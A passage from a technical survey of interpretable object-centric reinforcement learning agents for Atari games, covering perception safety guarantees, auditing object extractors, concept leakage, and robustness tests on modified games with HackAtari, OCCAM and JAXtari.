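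Their tree for Atari Pong, which had 769 nodes, was far less robust. They checked five random states and found that the largest error for which the action was guaranteed ranged from only 0.5 to 2.8. If these figures are in pixels, then under noise with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, the errors in the ball's two coordinates and the paddle's height would all be within 2.8 pixels in only about 27% of frames. In the other frames, the action may still be right, but it isn't guaranteed.

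Recent research on vehicles and robots also takes account of what happens after the action. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use "perception contracts", which state what a detector may report for each true state. A contract has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: the detector's reports always stay within the contract, h(x, e) ∈ M(x)
- Correctness: the system stays safe whatever permitted report the controller receives, f(x, g(M(x))) ⊆ R

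Here x is the true state, e stands for conditions such as the weather, h is the detector and M(x) is the set of permitted reports. The controller g turns a report into an action, f gives the next state, and R is a set of safe states. In Pong, a contract might allow an error of up to 5 pixels in the ball's height. One would then have to show that the detector's error never exceeds 5 pixels and that the paddle reaches the ball despite any error within that limit.

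The true state is unknown during driving, so the method considers every state that could have produced a given report and acts on the most dangerous one. Miao and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with 45 scenarios in which errors by the detectors, YOLO and LaneNet, had led to unsafe driving. The method kept the car safe in 33 of them (73%), and journeys took only 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the failures to detector errors that did not conform to the contract, which they had estimated from data.

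Other methods depend on a similar assumption. *VISION-SLS* (2026) describes a controller that stayed safe in 100% of tests on a small-scale driving task, compared with 93% for an earlier method, but the controller's safety guarantee requires a valid upper bound on the perception error. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) considers the worst possible sequence of errors over a fixed period, so it would cover a detector that repeats the same mistake, unlike tests with independent noise. But the calculation requires equations for how the system moves, which Bastani and colleagues did not have for Atari Pong.

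Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, replace the fixed limit with a probability. They use conformal prediction, which measures a detector's errors on labelled examples and then turns each new detector output into a set of states that contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A "shield" then allows only actions that are acceptable in every state in the set.

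For example, suppose 95% of errors in Pong's vertical distance are no larger than 7 pixels. If the reported distance is 24, the true distance is probably between 17 and 31, and "down" is correct throughout that range. If the reported distance is 12, the true distance could be anywhere from 5 to 19, and the tree would choose "stay" for some of those distances and "down" for others. In that case, a shield that required the tree's exact choice in every possible state would allow no action.

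Scarbro and colleagues encountered this problem in a simulated robot that followed the centre line of an airport taxiway. Raising the probability from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made failures less likely, but the sets of possible states grew and the robot more often had no permitted action. At 95%, it completed its task more often than a robot whose shield assumed perfect perception.

Even if the set for each frame is very likely to contain the true state, the chance that every set does so over a whole game can be low. If errors were independent, a 95% chance per frame would give only a 21% chance over 30 frames, and 99.5% would give 86%. The labelled examples also have to resemble the situations the agent will encounter. Scarbro and colleagues collected theirs by placing the robot at random on the taxiway, and they say they have not yet established the safety guarantee they want for a robot that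 chooses its own path.

These methods describe the state either as a fixed row of numbers or as one of a fixed set of categories. An error limit of 5 pixels does not cover a missing ball or a tree labelled as the player, so applying such a guarantee to an object list would require separate limits for these errors.

### What to check besides the rules

Someone auditing an agent that uses a trained extractor needs a log of each frame, its object list, the relations, the rules that applied and the action. Drawing the listed boxes on the frames makes most errors easy to spot, and drawing each object's recent path exposes swapped identities. In Atari, a program can also compare the object list with OCAtari's over many thousands of frames, though this comparison will miss any mistake the extractor learned from OCAtari's labels.

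Error rates are most useful when reported separately for each object and situation. If an extractor always finds both paddles in Pong but misses the ball in 15% of frames, its average miss rate across the three objects is 5%. The ball's overall rate can also hide differences between situations. Suppose the extractor misses the ball in 10 of 1,000 frames when it is far from the paddle and in 45 of 100 frames when it is close. The overall rate is 5%, but the ball is missing from almost half the frames in which its position matters most. Rare situations therefore need their own samples. As a rough guide, if 300 independently chosen frames of one situation contain no errors, the true error rate there is probably below 1%.

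The log also helps locate the fault behind a bad action. The auditor can correct the object list by hand and rerun the relation extractor and the rules. If the action becomes sensible, the object extractor was at fault; otherwise, the problem is in the relations or the rules. Koh and colleagues' interventions on x-ray concepts used the same principle.

The auditor can measure how much detection errors matter by keeping the rules fixed and changing only the object list given to them. The scores from Grandien and colleagues do not isolate this effect, because each policy learned from its own kind of list. The test should use the real extractor's errors and keep their order and context, so that a ball that disappears near the paddle for six frames also does so in the test. It should count lost points as well as changed actions, since one wrong action can matter more than many harmless ones.

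Some agents don't produce a list that an auditor can check in this way. The perception network used by Prabhakar and colleagues maps the image directly to probabilities for facts such as close(player, enemy), using true-or-false labels derived from OCAtari. An auditor can take a value near 0.5 as a sign that the network is unsure. But if the network is confident and wrong, the auditor can't tell from the facts alone whether it missed the enemy, mistook something else for it or misjudged the distance.

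## What the object list leaves out or lets in

An extractor that finds, names and places every object correctly can still mislead a policy, because someone decided in advance what counts as an object. The list may lack something the agent needs or include something no player could see. Some extractors also produce numbers that carry more information than their names suggest.

### What counts as an object

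In the OCAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues define objects as elements that are small relative to the agent and that the agent can interact with. Under this definition, the walls in Pong and the maze in Ms. Pac-Man are part of the background. Leaving out Pong's walls does little harm, since an agent can learn where they are by playing. Delfosse and colleagues expect more trouble in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze determines which way the player can go. RAM extraction cannot supply the maze, because the game's memory contains little or no information about it.

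Suppose Ms. Pac-Man is in a horizontal corridor. One ghost is 12 pixels above her, behind a wall, and would have to travel 90 pixels through the maze to reach her. Another is 40 pixels to her right in the same corridor. The second ghost is the more urgent threat, but a rule that uses straight-line distance responds to the first.

Someone reading the tree will find a sensible-looking rule, such as moving away when the nearest ghost is less than 15 pixels above. The tree can only test its inputs, which don't include walls, so it can't show when a wall makes that ghost harmless. The reader has to know the game well enough to notice that walls are missing.

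More generally, if two frames s and s′ produce the same list, the policy π has to choose the same action in both:

Ω(s) = Ω(s′) implies π(s) = π(s′)

Within a single maze, a tree could work around the missing walls. They never move, so a tree that receives the player's position could record which directions are open at each place. But if the maze has 60 junctions and each gets its own leaf, the tree needs 59 tests to tell them apart, before adding any for the ghosts. When the next level brings a new maze, the same object list may call for a different action, but the tree will still choose the old one. A policy that receives only the distances between objects has this problem even within one maze, because the same distances can occur in different places.

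A fixed layout can also end up in a tree as plain numbers. INTERPRETER removes features that never change, such as the coordinates of Kangaroo's ladders, and Kohler and colleagues explain that the tree's thresholds encode them instead. If a ladder is at x = 132, "the player is left of the ladder" becomes "x is less than 132". The action is the same, but the reader has to work out that 132 is the ladder's position. Delfosse and colleagues made it possible to move the ladders in JAXtari, but this rule would still send the kangaroo to 132.

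### Missing properties and dropped objects

The list can include an object but omit a property that matters. In Skiing, the right action may depend on which way the skier is pointing. Without orientation, a skier at a given position has the same entry whether it points left or right. OCAtari therefore includes orientation in this game, and the guided SCoBots kept it in only two of nine games, Skiing and Seaquest.

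The skier's movement can partly replace orientation as an input. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) trained neural agents on frames that showed only the objects. In one version, plain white rectangles replaced the objects, which hid the skier's orientation. These agents scored −3,264 in Skiing, against −3,204 for agents that saw ordinary pixels, after the researchers had adapted the game's reward for training. The network received the last four frames, so it could probably infer the skier's direction from its path. A tree can do the same only if its inputs include velocity or earlier positions.

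In Ms. Pac-Man, colour distinguishes vulnerable ghosts from dangerous ones, so a rule without access to colour has to treat both kinds alike. In Blüml and colleagues' experiments, agents scored 5,880 when the objects kept their appearance and 4,833 when the objects were shown as white rectangles.

Filtering out score displays is usually harmless, and it removes a possible shortcut. But some displays describe the state of the game. Nobody could write the first NEXUS rule for Seaquest, for example, without the oxygen bar and the count of divers.

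According to Delfosse and colleagues, the guided SCoBots also keep at most four objects of a class in Freeway and Bowling, and at most two in Kangaroo and Skiing. With two flags, a skier can steer through one gate but cannot prepare for the next. In Freeway, a chicken crosses ten lanes of traffic. Suppose the four nearest cars have just passed the chicken, while a fifth is 50 pixels away in the next lane and approaching at 5 pixels per step. The fifth car will arrive in 10 steps, but it is not in the list. A missed detection would leave zeros in the row of relations, but here every place is full, so the row doesn't show that a car is missing. The guided SCoBots still scored about as well in Freeway as the unguided ones, so the dropped cars seldom mattered.

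### When one object stands in for another

An agent that lacks something it needs may find a substitute in the object list. In River Raid, the player flies a jet along a river and crashes on touching the bank. Blüml and colleagues' object-only frames left out the river, yet agents trained on them scored between 7,939 and 8,160, slightly more than agents trained on ordinary pixels, which scored 7,849. The researchers conclude that an agent can learn the river by playing.

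To use what it has learned, the agent also needs information about its position along the river. Ships, bridges and fuel depots could serve as landmarks, because the game places them in the same pattern each time. A tree trained to imitate such an agent might contain the rule "if the fuel depot is left of x = 70, steer right". A reader would probably think the agent was avoiding the depot, when it was following the river, which bends right just after the depot.

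Blüml and colleagues then tested the agents on a straight river of constant width. Scores fell to between 2,705 and 2,932 for the agents trained on object-only frames, but only to 6,689 for the pixel agents. This fits the idea that the object-only agents had memorised the old river, although the experiment does not show which objects they used as landmarks. The agents were neural networks, so they had no explicit rules to inspect.

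### Information no player could see

RAM extraction also adds information, because it includes objects the game has not drawn. Delfosse and colleagues measured how often this happens, using vision extraction as the reference. The table gives their results for a trained DQN agent.

| Game | Share of RAM-listed objects that vision extraction also found | Share of objects found by vision extraction that were in the RAM list |
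|---|---|---|
| Alien | 51% | 97% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 72% | 99% |
| Pong | 94% | 99% |
| Breakout | 99.5% | 100% |

In Alien, vision extraction missed nearly half of the objects in the RAM list, including about a fifth of the entries for the player's figure.

Not all of these extra entries give the agent an unfair advantage. Some may be decoding errors, and others appear after the player dies, when the game stops drawing some objects but the agent cannot act anyway. Blinking is also a smaller problem than it seems, because a person watching a television sees the object flicker, and many pixel agents receive the brighter value of each pixel from the last two frames, which restores an object drawn on only one of them. Objects hidden behind others, as in Fishing Derby, are a clearer case of unfair advantage.

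Rules learned from such lists may fail with an extractor that detects only what is drawn on the screen. Suppose the game draws the ball only on even-numbered frames, and the extractor receives single frames. If the agent acts on every fifth frame, the ball is missing every other time. If it acts on every fourth frame, the ball is either always there or never there, depending on the first frame. A tree trained on RAM lists has not encountered either situation in training. If missing relations are set to zero, acting on every fifth frame would make the small Pong tree leave the paddle still at every second decision and take about twice as long to reach the ball.

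Delfosse and colleagues suggest training the policy on RAM lists for speed, then fine-tuning it with a learned extractor. They also note that a learned extractor can replace OCAtari after training, but with lower scores. Another solution is to delete from the RAM list whatever vision extraction would not find, but running vision extraction on every frame would lose much of the speed advantage. JAXtari avoids the choice by listing only objects on the screen.

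RAM extraction also provides class labels and identities without extra processing. The formal definition of SCoBots assumes that every object has an identity and appears in the list at most once. If two identical aliens cross paths, a person or a tracker may mix them up, but RAM extraction can still tell them apart. A rule about "enemy 2" can therefore depend on a distinction that is invisible on the screen.

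### Information carried under a label

Concept leakage means that the value of a concept carries information its name doesn't cover. Mahinpei and colleagues and Margeloiu and colleagues described it in concept bottleneck models in 2021. As *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) explains, a concept's value is often a probability instead of a plain yes or no. Small differences between probabilities can reveal other concepts or the answer to the task. The paper defines task leakage as

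I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's value for it, Y is the right answer and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Suppose someone trains an extractor and a policy for Pong together, and one of the extractor's outputs is "ball present". If the ball is always there, the true value is always 1 and gives no information about the right action, so I(C; Y) = 0. But the extractor could learn to output 0.91 when the paddle should go up and 0.97 when it should go down. Both values round to 1, so the extractor is 100% accurate on this concept. A tree could then play the game with the single test "ball present > 0.94". If the two actions are equally common, I(Ĉ; Y) is 1 bit.

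The odd threshold would make a careful reader suspicious, but leakage is harder to notice in coordinates. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) notes that its description of bottleneck models also covers continuous concepts, which would include positions. If an auditor accepts errors of up to 2 pixels in either direction, each coordinate can take five whole-number values, centred on the true one. These can encode log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits, while a choice among "up", "down" and "stay" needs at most 1.6. A single coordinate could therefore carry the whole decision and still pass the accuracy check.

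This requires training that rewards the extractor for encoding the extra information. The next table compares the components on that point.

| Component | Does the game's reward change it? | Risk of leakage |
|---|---|---|
| OCAtari and JAXtari | No, they are fixed code | None |
| SPACE with MOC, as Grandien and colleagues used it | No, training ended before the agent learned to play | Low, though the policy could exploit regular errors |
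| INSIGHT's perception network | Yes | Real, though a separate loss keeps coordinates near the recorded boxes |
| GRAIL's valuation functions | Yes | Meanings can shift, but each function receives only the relative position of two objects |

SCoBots' handwritten relations don't add leakage, but they pass on any that is already in the coordinates. Leakage is more likely when the object list is incomplete. For example, if an agent needs to know the maze layout but its list leaves out the walls, reward could lead a trainable extractor to encode the walls as small shifts in the player's position.

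INSIGHT's coordinates became more accurate during play for the objects its policy uses, but accuracy does not rule out leakage. One of its equations for Pong gives a large coefficient to the enemy's horizontal position. The true position never changes, but the equation uses a network's estimate, which can vary slightly from frame to frame. The large coefficient magnifies these variations, which may be noise or may contain information about the right action.

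Leakage is difficult to detect because it does not directly harm performance, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. Its test starts with the concepts that are least related to the answer and adds the others one at a time. At each stage, it trains one simple classifier on the true values and another on the model's values, then compares their F1 scores:

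gap = F1(model's values) − F1(true values)

A positive gap means that the model's values carry more information about the answer than the true concepts do. For an Atari agent, OCAtari could supply the true values, and the answer could be a strong player's action. The enemy's horizontal position in Pong would be a good first test, because its true value cannot predict anything. If INSIGHT's estimate of this position predicted the action, the estimate would be leaking information.

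*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead compares the model's accuracy with the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. If the best possible is 80% and the model reaches 86%, the leakage is 6 percentage points. The paper also warns that correcting a concept by hand can make a leaky model less accurate, because the correction removes the extra information the model was using. So if an auditor tries to locate a fault by correcting the object list and rerunning the rules, and the action gets worse, they may blame the rules when the extractor was at fault.

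One remedy, described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), is to reduce each concept to yes or no before the policy receives it. This would stop the extractor from encoding extra information in the difference between 0.91 and 0.97, but it would also remove any indication of how sure the extractor is. Rounding coordinates to whole pixels is less effective because a shift of 1 or 2 pixels remains after rounding. Training the extractor separately and then freezing it removes the cause, but loses the accuracy that INSIGHT gained during play.

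### Filling the gaps

The most general way to supply missing information is a residual channel, which passes unlabelled numbers from a neural network to the action selector alongside the named concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues made this channel optional in their 2023 work on multi-agent tasks. Delfosse and colleagues left such a channel out of SCoBots to keep the policy understandable. Their paper uses the term "residual link" only for passing named properties through unchanged, which keeps them readable.

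An unlabelled channel might let a policy use the maze without anyone having to describe it. But the channel can carry anything, including the position of the enemy's paddle after someone has pruned it from the list. A leakage test that looks for accuracy above the best possible from the true concepts also stops working, because a model with such a channel can legitimately exceed that limit. BlendRL's neural policy raises the same difficulty, although its mixing weight at least shows how much that policy contributes. To test how much an agent relies on an unlabelled channel, an auditor could replace the channel's numbers with their averages and let the agent play. If a Pong score fell from 18 to 17, the named concepts would account for most of the play. If it fell to −15, they would explain very little, although some of the drop could come from the unfamiliar input.

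A person can instead add the missing information as a named input. With four true-or-false inputs for whether there is a wall above, below, left or right of Ms. Pac-Man, a tree could determine which moves are possible. These inputs would not help it compare the two ghosts in the earlier example. For that, the OCAtari and SCoBots papers both suggest path-finding algorithms such as A\*, which searches a map for the shortest route. The list would then contain path distances of 90 and 40 pixels, and the rule "avoid the nearest ghost" would correctly respond to the ghost 40 pixels away.

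Path-finding requires someone to supply a map of every maze, and Delfosse and colleagues had not found a suitable way to represent one. It also moves part of the reasoning out of the tree. A reader who sees the test "path distance to ghost < 50" has to trust the map and the search, and a wall missing from the map would make a sensible rule fail.

Another option is to keep the picture and add the objects to it. In *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026) report that agents trained on both were more robust and learned from less experience than agents trained on pixels alone. This input leaves nothing out, but the policy that uses it is an ordinary neural network.

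### Testing whether the list is complete

An obvious test is to train one agent on the object list and another on pixels. If the pixel agent plays much better, the list may be missing something. Blüml and colleagues' 2025 results show that the test also needs a third agent, trained on a format they call "planes". This format gives the network one black-and-white image per class of object, with a rectangle at each object's position. Like the object list, it contains no background. Each agent was trained three times, and each score is the average of the middle half of the results.

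| Game | Object list | Planes | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,697 | 7,188 | 3,174 |
| Amidar | 199 | 526 | 565 |
| Breakout | 49 | 380 | 290 |
| Boxing | 100 | 99 | 96 |
| Freeway | 30.4 | 33.2 | 31.8 |

The list's poor result in Ms. Pac-Man seems to come mostly from its format rather than from the missing maze. The planes lack the maze too, yet they scored more than twice as much as the pixels. If the extractor counts pellets as objects, they would outline some of the corridors in the planes, but the list could contain the same pellets. Blüml and colleagues believe that a list loses the spatial relations between objects. The list agents also received two frames instead of four, and a row of numbers needs a different kind of network from an image.

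Equal scores between object-only and pixel agents do not show that an object list is complete. In River Raid, the two kinds of agent scored equally well until the river changed. An agent with access to pixels also does not necessarily use everything in them. The pixel agent that scored 3,174 in Ms. Pac-Man scored between 101 and 561 in three later mazes, although the walls were visible in its input.

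A fairer test would keep the format and network fixed and add only the suspected missing information. For a readable policy, one could record a strong player's actions and train two decision trees of the same size to predict them, one from the list alone and one from the list plus the four wall inputs. If accuracy on new frames rose from, say, 78% to 90%, the walls would be worth adding. The frames should come from several mazes, because in a single maze the player's position already determines where the walls are.

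## Testing the agents on changed games

Anyone who has read a policy can predict how it will act in situations not seen in training, and an altered game can test the prediction. If a decision tree for Pong really moves the paddle according to the ball's height, it should keep winning when the opponent changes colour or stands still. If it starts losing, the reader has missed something.

Simpler versions of a game make the fairest tests. An agent with sound rules might fail when the ball moves faster, as a person might. But an agent that can guide a chicken across ten lanes of moving cars should have no trouble when the cars are parked.

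### Simplified games and human players

HackAtari, the tool behind LazyEnemy, offers more than 220 variations of 33 games. It creates them by overwriting the emulator's memory during play, so the game's own code uses the altered values. It can stop the monkeys from appearing in Kangaroo, keep the ice floes from drifting in Frostbite, and swap the boxers' positions or turn them red and blue in Boxing.

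In a 2025 paper, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues used HackAtari to compare agents and people on 17 games. The agents were trained only on the ordinary games, then tested on 15 simplifications without further training. People generally coped with the simplified games, but the agents often lost much of their score. The paper gives the number of human participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another.

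To compare games with different scoring systems, the researchers used a measure called performance change, which Delfosse and colleagues also use for JAXtari:

PC = [(S_mod − R_mod) − (S_org − R_org)] / |S_org − R_org|

S is the agent's score and R is the score of random play, each measured in both the modified and the original game. A PC of 0 means the agent's advantage over random play is unchanged, and −1 means the agent has lost all of it. The PPO agent in the HackAtari paper scored 16.0 in ordinary Pong and −12.6 in the LazyEnemy version, where random play scores −20.1. If random play scores the same in ordinary Pong, PC is (7.5 − 36.1) / 36.1, or −0.79.

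The formula compares the agent with random play but does not account for how many points are available in the changed game. If a change removes half of the points, even a perfect player will have a PC of about −0.5. Agents earned most of their points in the original Kangaroo by punching monkeys, so some of their collapse in the version without monkeys was unavoidable. Their failure to collect the points for climbing is more revealing.

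SCoBots had the smallest overall drop in score of all the agents, at about 20%. They lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 simplifications and 30% or more on the other six, even though those changes made the game easier. Other agents that received objects instead of pixels withstood colour changes, but most gameplay changes still lowered their scores.

### Changes of colour and changes of gameplay

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, in *Balancing Abstraction and Spatial Relationships for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, show this pattern game by game. They trained neural agents with PPO on four kinds of input and tested them on HackAtari's variations. "Object masks" are ordinary frames with everything outside the objects' boxes blacked out. "Binary masks" also replace each object with a plain white rectangle. Each score is an average over three training runs, with ten games per run.

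| Game and version | Pixels | Object list | Object masks | Binary masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 91.1 | 86.3 | 93.1 | 93.4 |
| Red and blue boxers | 3.1 | 89.6 | 45.4 | 94.3 |
| Swapped positions | 56.7 | 36.4 | −6.1 | 41.3 |
| Breakout | 152.7 | 34.3 | 217.9 | 213.7 |
| Red bricks | 228.2 | 37.5 | 237.8 | 247.5 |
| Red paddle | 8.2 | 44.6 | 17.5 | 229.2 |
| Freeway | 31.9 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 33.0 |
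| Black cars | 22.9 | 31.4 | 22.5 | 33.1 |
| Frostbite | 294 | 253 | 283 | 272 |
| Motionless ice | 61 | 155 | 83 | 100 |
| Pong | 15.4 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 18.6 |
| LazyEnemy | −10.2 | −17.6 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,073 | 2,579 | 4,293 | 4,264 |
| Second maze | 366 | 463 | 405 | 546 |

The new colours made almost no difference to agents with an object list or binary masks. The paper's text attributes this robustness to object masks, but that must be a mistake, because object masks keep the colours and agents using them scored lower in three of the four colour tests. One successful test proves little, since the pixel agent played Breakout better than usual with red bricks but could hardly play at all with a red paddle.

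The object-list agent did worse after every change to positions, movement or layout. Its smallest loss was in Frostbite, where it kept about three-fifths of its score.

The Boxing results suggest that some of these agents had learned to rely on the boxers' positions. A binary mask shows both boxers as white rectangles, yet the agent using it scored 93.4, so it must have told them apart by something other than appearance, such as which side each one starts on. When the boxers swapped positions, its average fell to 41.3, with a standard deviation of 57.8, so some games went well and others very badly. The agent with object masks did even worse after the swap, scoring −6.1, even though its masks showed which boxer was which, so it had apparently learned to rely on position too.

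Changing an object's colour leaves the object list unchanged only if the extractor still finds and names the object correctly. A program that reads the emulator's memory finds a car whatever its colour. OCAtari's vision extraction searches for exact colours, so it would miss the black cars, and a detector trained on the original frames might miss or mislabel them. An agent that plays from pixels through a learned extractor could therefore fail the colour tests even if its policy never uses colour.

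### Where positions are measured from

How much a gameplay change lowers an agent's score depends partly on how the list describes an object's position. Derstroff and colleagues also tested their agents on changed games with positions measured either from a corner of the screen (absolute) or from a key object (relative). The table gives their scores for Alien, in which the player destroys eggs in a maze while avoiding aliens. The "fixed-row" network identifies objects by their place in the list, while the transformer does not depend on their order.

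| Version of Alien | Transformer, relative | Fixed-row network, relative | Transformer, absolute | Fixed-row network, absolute | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,511 | 1,658 | 474 | 748 | 1,644 |
| Whole scene shifted at random | 1,686 | 1,613 | 242 | 584 | 277 |
| Object list shuffled | 1,639 | 310 | 494 | 228 | – |
| Only one egg left | 1,584 | 1,741 | 100 | 60 | 1,908 |

Shifting the whole scene doesn't change the distances between objects, so the agents with relative positions played about as well as before. The pixel agent lost five-sixths of its score. In Amidar, another maze game, the pixel agent fell from 578 to 22 after a shift, while the fixed-row network with relative positions fell from 347 to 305.

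In the HackAtari simplification with one egg left, agents with absolute positions lost 79% and 92% of their scores, while agents with relative positions lost nothing. Scores varied widely between games, with standard deviations of about 500 to 700 for the agents with relative positions, but the gap between the two kinds of agent is too large to be noise. It may also help explain why SCoBots held up comparatively well, since most of their inputs are distances between objects.

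A person can predict such failures by reading a tree, whereas finding them in a neural policy requires an experiment. Shifting the scene will break a test that compares an object's position with a fixed number, but not one that compares two objects. A test on "enemy 2" will go wrong if the order of the object list changes, as the fixed-row networks did when Derstroff and colleagues shuffled the list.

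### What a drop can mean

A lower score on a changed game has several possible causes. The policy may use a shortcut that the change has broken, as in Pong. The input may lack something that only now matters. The agent may have reached a state for which it had no training, such as standing on ice that doesn't move. If the agent uses a learned extractor, the object list may also have become inaccurate. An auditor can separate these causes in three steps:

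1. Compare the object list with frames from the changed game. If objects are missing or have the wrong names, repair the extractor before drawing any conclusion about the policy.
2. Train a new agent on the changed game with the same kind of input. If it plays well, the input contains enough information, and the fault is in what the first agent learned.
3. Run the original policy on the changed game and record the path through the tree for each bad action. A path that depends on an irrelevant object points to a shortcut. A path that few training frames ever followed points to an unfamiliar state.

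The second step gives a clear answer for LazyEnemy, because an agent can learn to play it well. It would mislead for the version of Kangaroo without monkeys or coconuts, where even an agent trained on it scored nothing, probably because it explored too little and not because of its input.

The object-list agent's low score in Ms. Pac-Man's second maze is harder to explain. Its list left out the walls, but the pixel agent could see them and did no better. Both agents had probably learned routes through one particular maze, and adding walls to the list would not by itself have prevented that.

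Only the third step requires a readable policy. If the policy is a neural network, the auditor can see the scores and watch the agent play, but has to design another change to the game to test each new guess about the cause.

A steady score is also limited evidence, because each change tests only the cues it separates. In Pong, an agent that follows the enemy's paddle instead of the ball would pass every colour test, because the paddle moves with the ball whatever their colours.

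### Removing the background instead of the neural network

An object list may not be the best way to build an agent that keeps playing well when the game changes. Blüml and colleagues make this case in their 2025 paper with OCCAM (Object-Centric Attention via Masking), which removes the background from each frame and gives the result to an ordinary convolutional network. Because the network still works from an image, nobody has to decide which properties or relations the policy will need.

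Blüml and colleagues tested four kinds of mask: object masks, binary masks, planes and "class masks", which shade each rectangle according to its class. The table shows their Pong scores. Each score is the average of the middle half of the results from three training runs. "Hidden enemy" is the version called NoEnemy earlier.

| Input | What the policy receives about each object | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy | Hidden enemy |
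|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Its appearance, with the background | 21 | −4.4 | – |
| Object masks | Its appearance | 21 | 20.0 | 21 |
| Binary masks | A white rectangle | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Class masks | A rectangle shaded by class | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| Planes | A rectangle in the image for its class | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| Object list | Numbers | 21 | −21.0 | −20.9 |

All six agents played ordinary Pong perfectly. On LazyEnemy, every masked agent still won on average, but the agent with the object list lost every point. Delfosse and colleagues argued in the SCoBots paper that fixing the Pong fault requires symbolic extraction, meaning named objects with explicit properties. Blüml and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, conclude from these scores that symbolic extraction isn't required.

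This is strong evidence that an object list does not by itself prevent the shortcut. The list may even encourage it, because it presents the enemy's height and the ball's height in the same way, as two numbers. In an image, the enemy is at the far side of the screen, while the ball bounces off the agent's own paddle. Blüml and colleagues think the ball's closeness to the paddle helps the masked agents, because a convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels first.

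Nearness can't be the whole explanation, because the pixel agent used the same kind of network and still lost. Masking must also contribute, but it is not obvious how, since Pong's background is nearly empty.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Agents using object masks scored 20.0 on LazyEnemy in this paper and 8.6 in the group's shorter one. Pixel agents trained with PPO scored −4.4, −10.2, −12.6 and −15 on LazyEnemy in four papers from the same group. Masking consistently helps, but there were too few training runs to estimate by how much.

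The comparison also leaves out the pruning that repaired the SCoBots. A person could prune a mask the same way, by leaving out the enemy's rectangle, and the guarantee would be just as strong. Both methods require someone to know beforehand that the enemy is the problem.

That knowledge is harder to get from a masked agent. The mask rules out some explanations, since a policy that receives only white rectangles cannot depend on colour or background. But the ball and both paddles remain visible, and the mask doesn't show which of them the network uses. Two masked agents could both score 21 in ordinary Pong, one by following the ball and the other by following the enemy paddle. The researchers knew to test for this difference because someone had read a SCoBot's tree.

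Object masks and binary masks need only boxes from the extractor, so swapping the labels of two paddles would not affect them. Class masks and planes also need correct classes. Planes were generally the best choice across games, but training with them took 6 to 10 hours per run, compared with 2 to 4 for the other masks and less than 2 for the object list.

Blüml and colleagues present OCCAM as needing no game-specific extraction, but in their experiments they made the masks with OCAtari, which contains handwritten code for each game. The masks' robustness to new colours therefore needs the same qualification as the object list's. A motion detector could supply the boxes instead, though it might lose objects that stand still.

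Masking also helped little with many changes to how a game works. Scores fell sharply when the cars in Freeway behaved differently and when the river in River Raid was straightened. Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that the success in Pong does not carry over consistently to other games.

In their 2026 paper, Blüml and colleagues concentrate on planes, which they call object channels. They report that these channels substantially improve robustness to changed games without further training, while scores on the ordinary games stay competitive. The channels keep the layout of the screen, so a standard network can use them without redesign. They may well be a better choice than a SCoBot for someone who only needs a robust agent, but someone who has to explain a decision still has the same kind of network to explain.

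### Changing the rules in JAXtari

HackAtari can alter only what the game keeps in memory, so it can't change Kangaroo's ladders, and many of its variations just switch something off. In JAXtari, a researcher can replace any part of the game's code. Besides moving the ladders, Delfosse and colleagues can subtract points for punching or turn bonuses into penalties. They can also replace a coconut with a larger fireball by naming a new picture and setting its width to 16 and its height to 12.

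There are two ways to write a modification. An "internal" modification changes the game before it starts, for instance by replacing the function that controls the monkeys with one that does nothing. A "post-step" modification lets the game compute each step as usual and then edits the result, for instance by erasing any monkeys. Post-step modifications are easier to write for only moving or hiding an object. But they run after the game's rules, so a monkey might still affect the player in the step before it disappears. Two modifications with the same description may therefore behave slightly differently.

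Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 unmodified games and tested them on the modified versions, with three training runs per game and ten test games per run. Performance fell in most cases, including on simplified games. In several games, agents that played from pixels failed when the sprites (the small pictures that represent objects) changed, although the game worked exactly as before. The tests took two hours in total on a GPU.

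The researchers also report the average size of the change regardless of direction, which stayed well above zero. This is weaker evidence of damage than the falls in score, because chance alone makes it positive. If each average score has a random error of 10%, two scores for an agent that plays equally well in both versions will still differ by about 11% on average. To show real damage, scores must fall more often and further than such errors would explain.

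Delfosse and colleagues warn that some modifications do not meaningfully test generalisation, because they change the aim of the game or the best way to play it. They recommend reporting different kinds of change separately. The examples below, all from JAXtari's catalogue, show why.

| Kind of change | Example | How to interpret a lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | Freeway's cars become bicycles | The policy or its extractor depends on appearance |
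| Simplification | Breakout's paddle is always large | The policy probably depends on details of the original game |
| Dynamics | Breakout's ball drifts steadily to the right | The policy may have learned the old motion correctly |
| Reward | Alien punishes the player for killing and shooting enemies | The agent is still pursuing the aim it learned |
| Harder version | Breakout's paddle is only 4 pixels wide | Even a sound policy may miss more balls |

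Removing the opponents from Enduro doesn't make the game easier, because the aim is to overtake cars and even a perfect driver would have no way to score on an empty road. By contrast, Symbolic NEXUS scored higher in Seaquest when the threats were removed, which still left divers to rescue.

The catalogue is still uneven, with eight modifications for Alien and 14 for Bank Heist but none for Amidar, Asterix or Centipede. The results also come from neural agents, so they do not show how a readable policy would handle changes that memory edits cannot make. Moving a ladder in Kangaroo would be a good first test. Beforehand, a reader could write down which trees should still guide the agent to the ladder.
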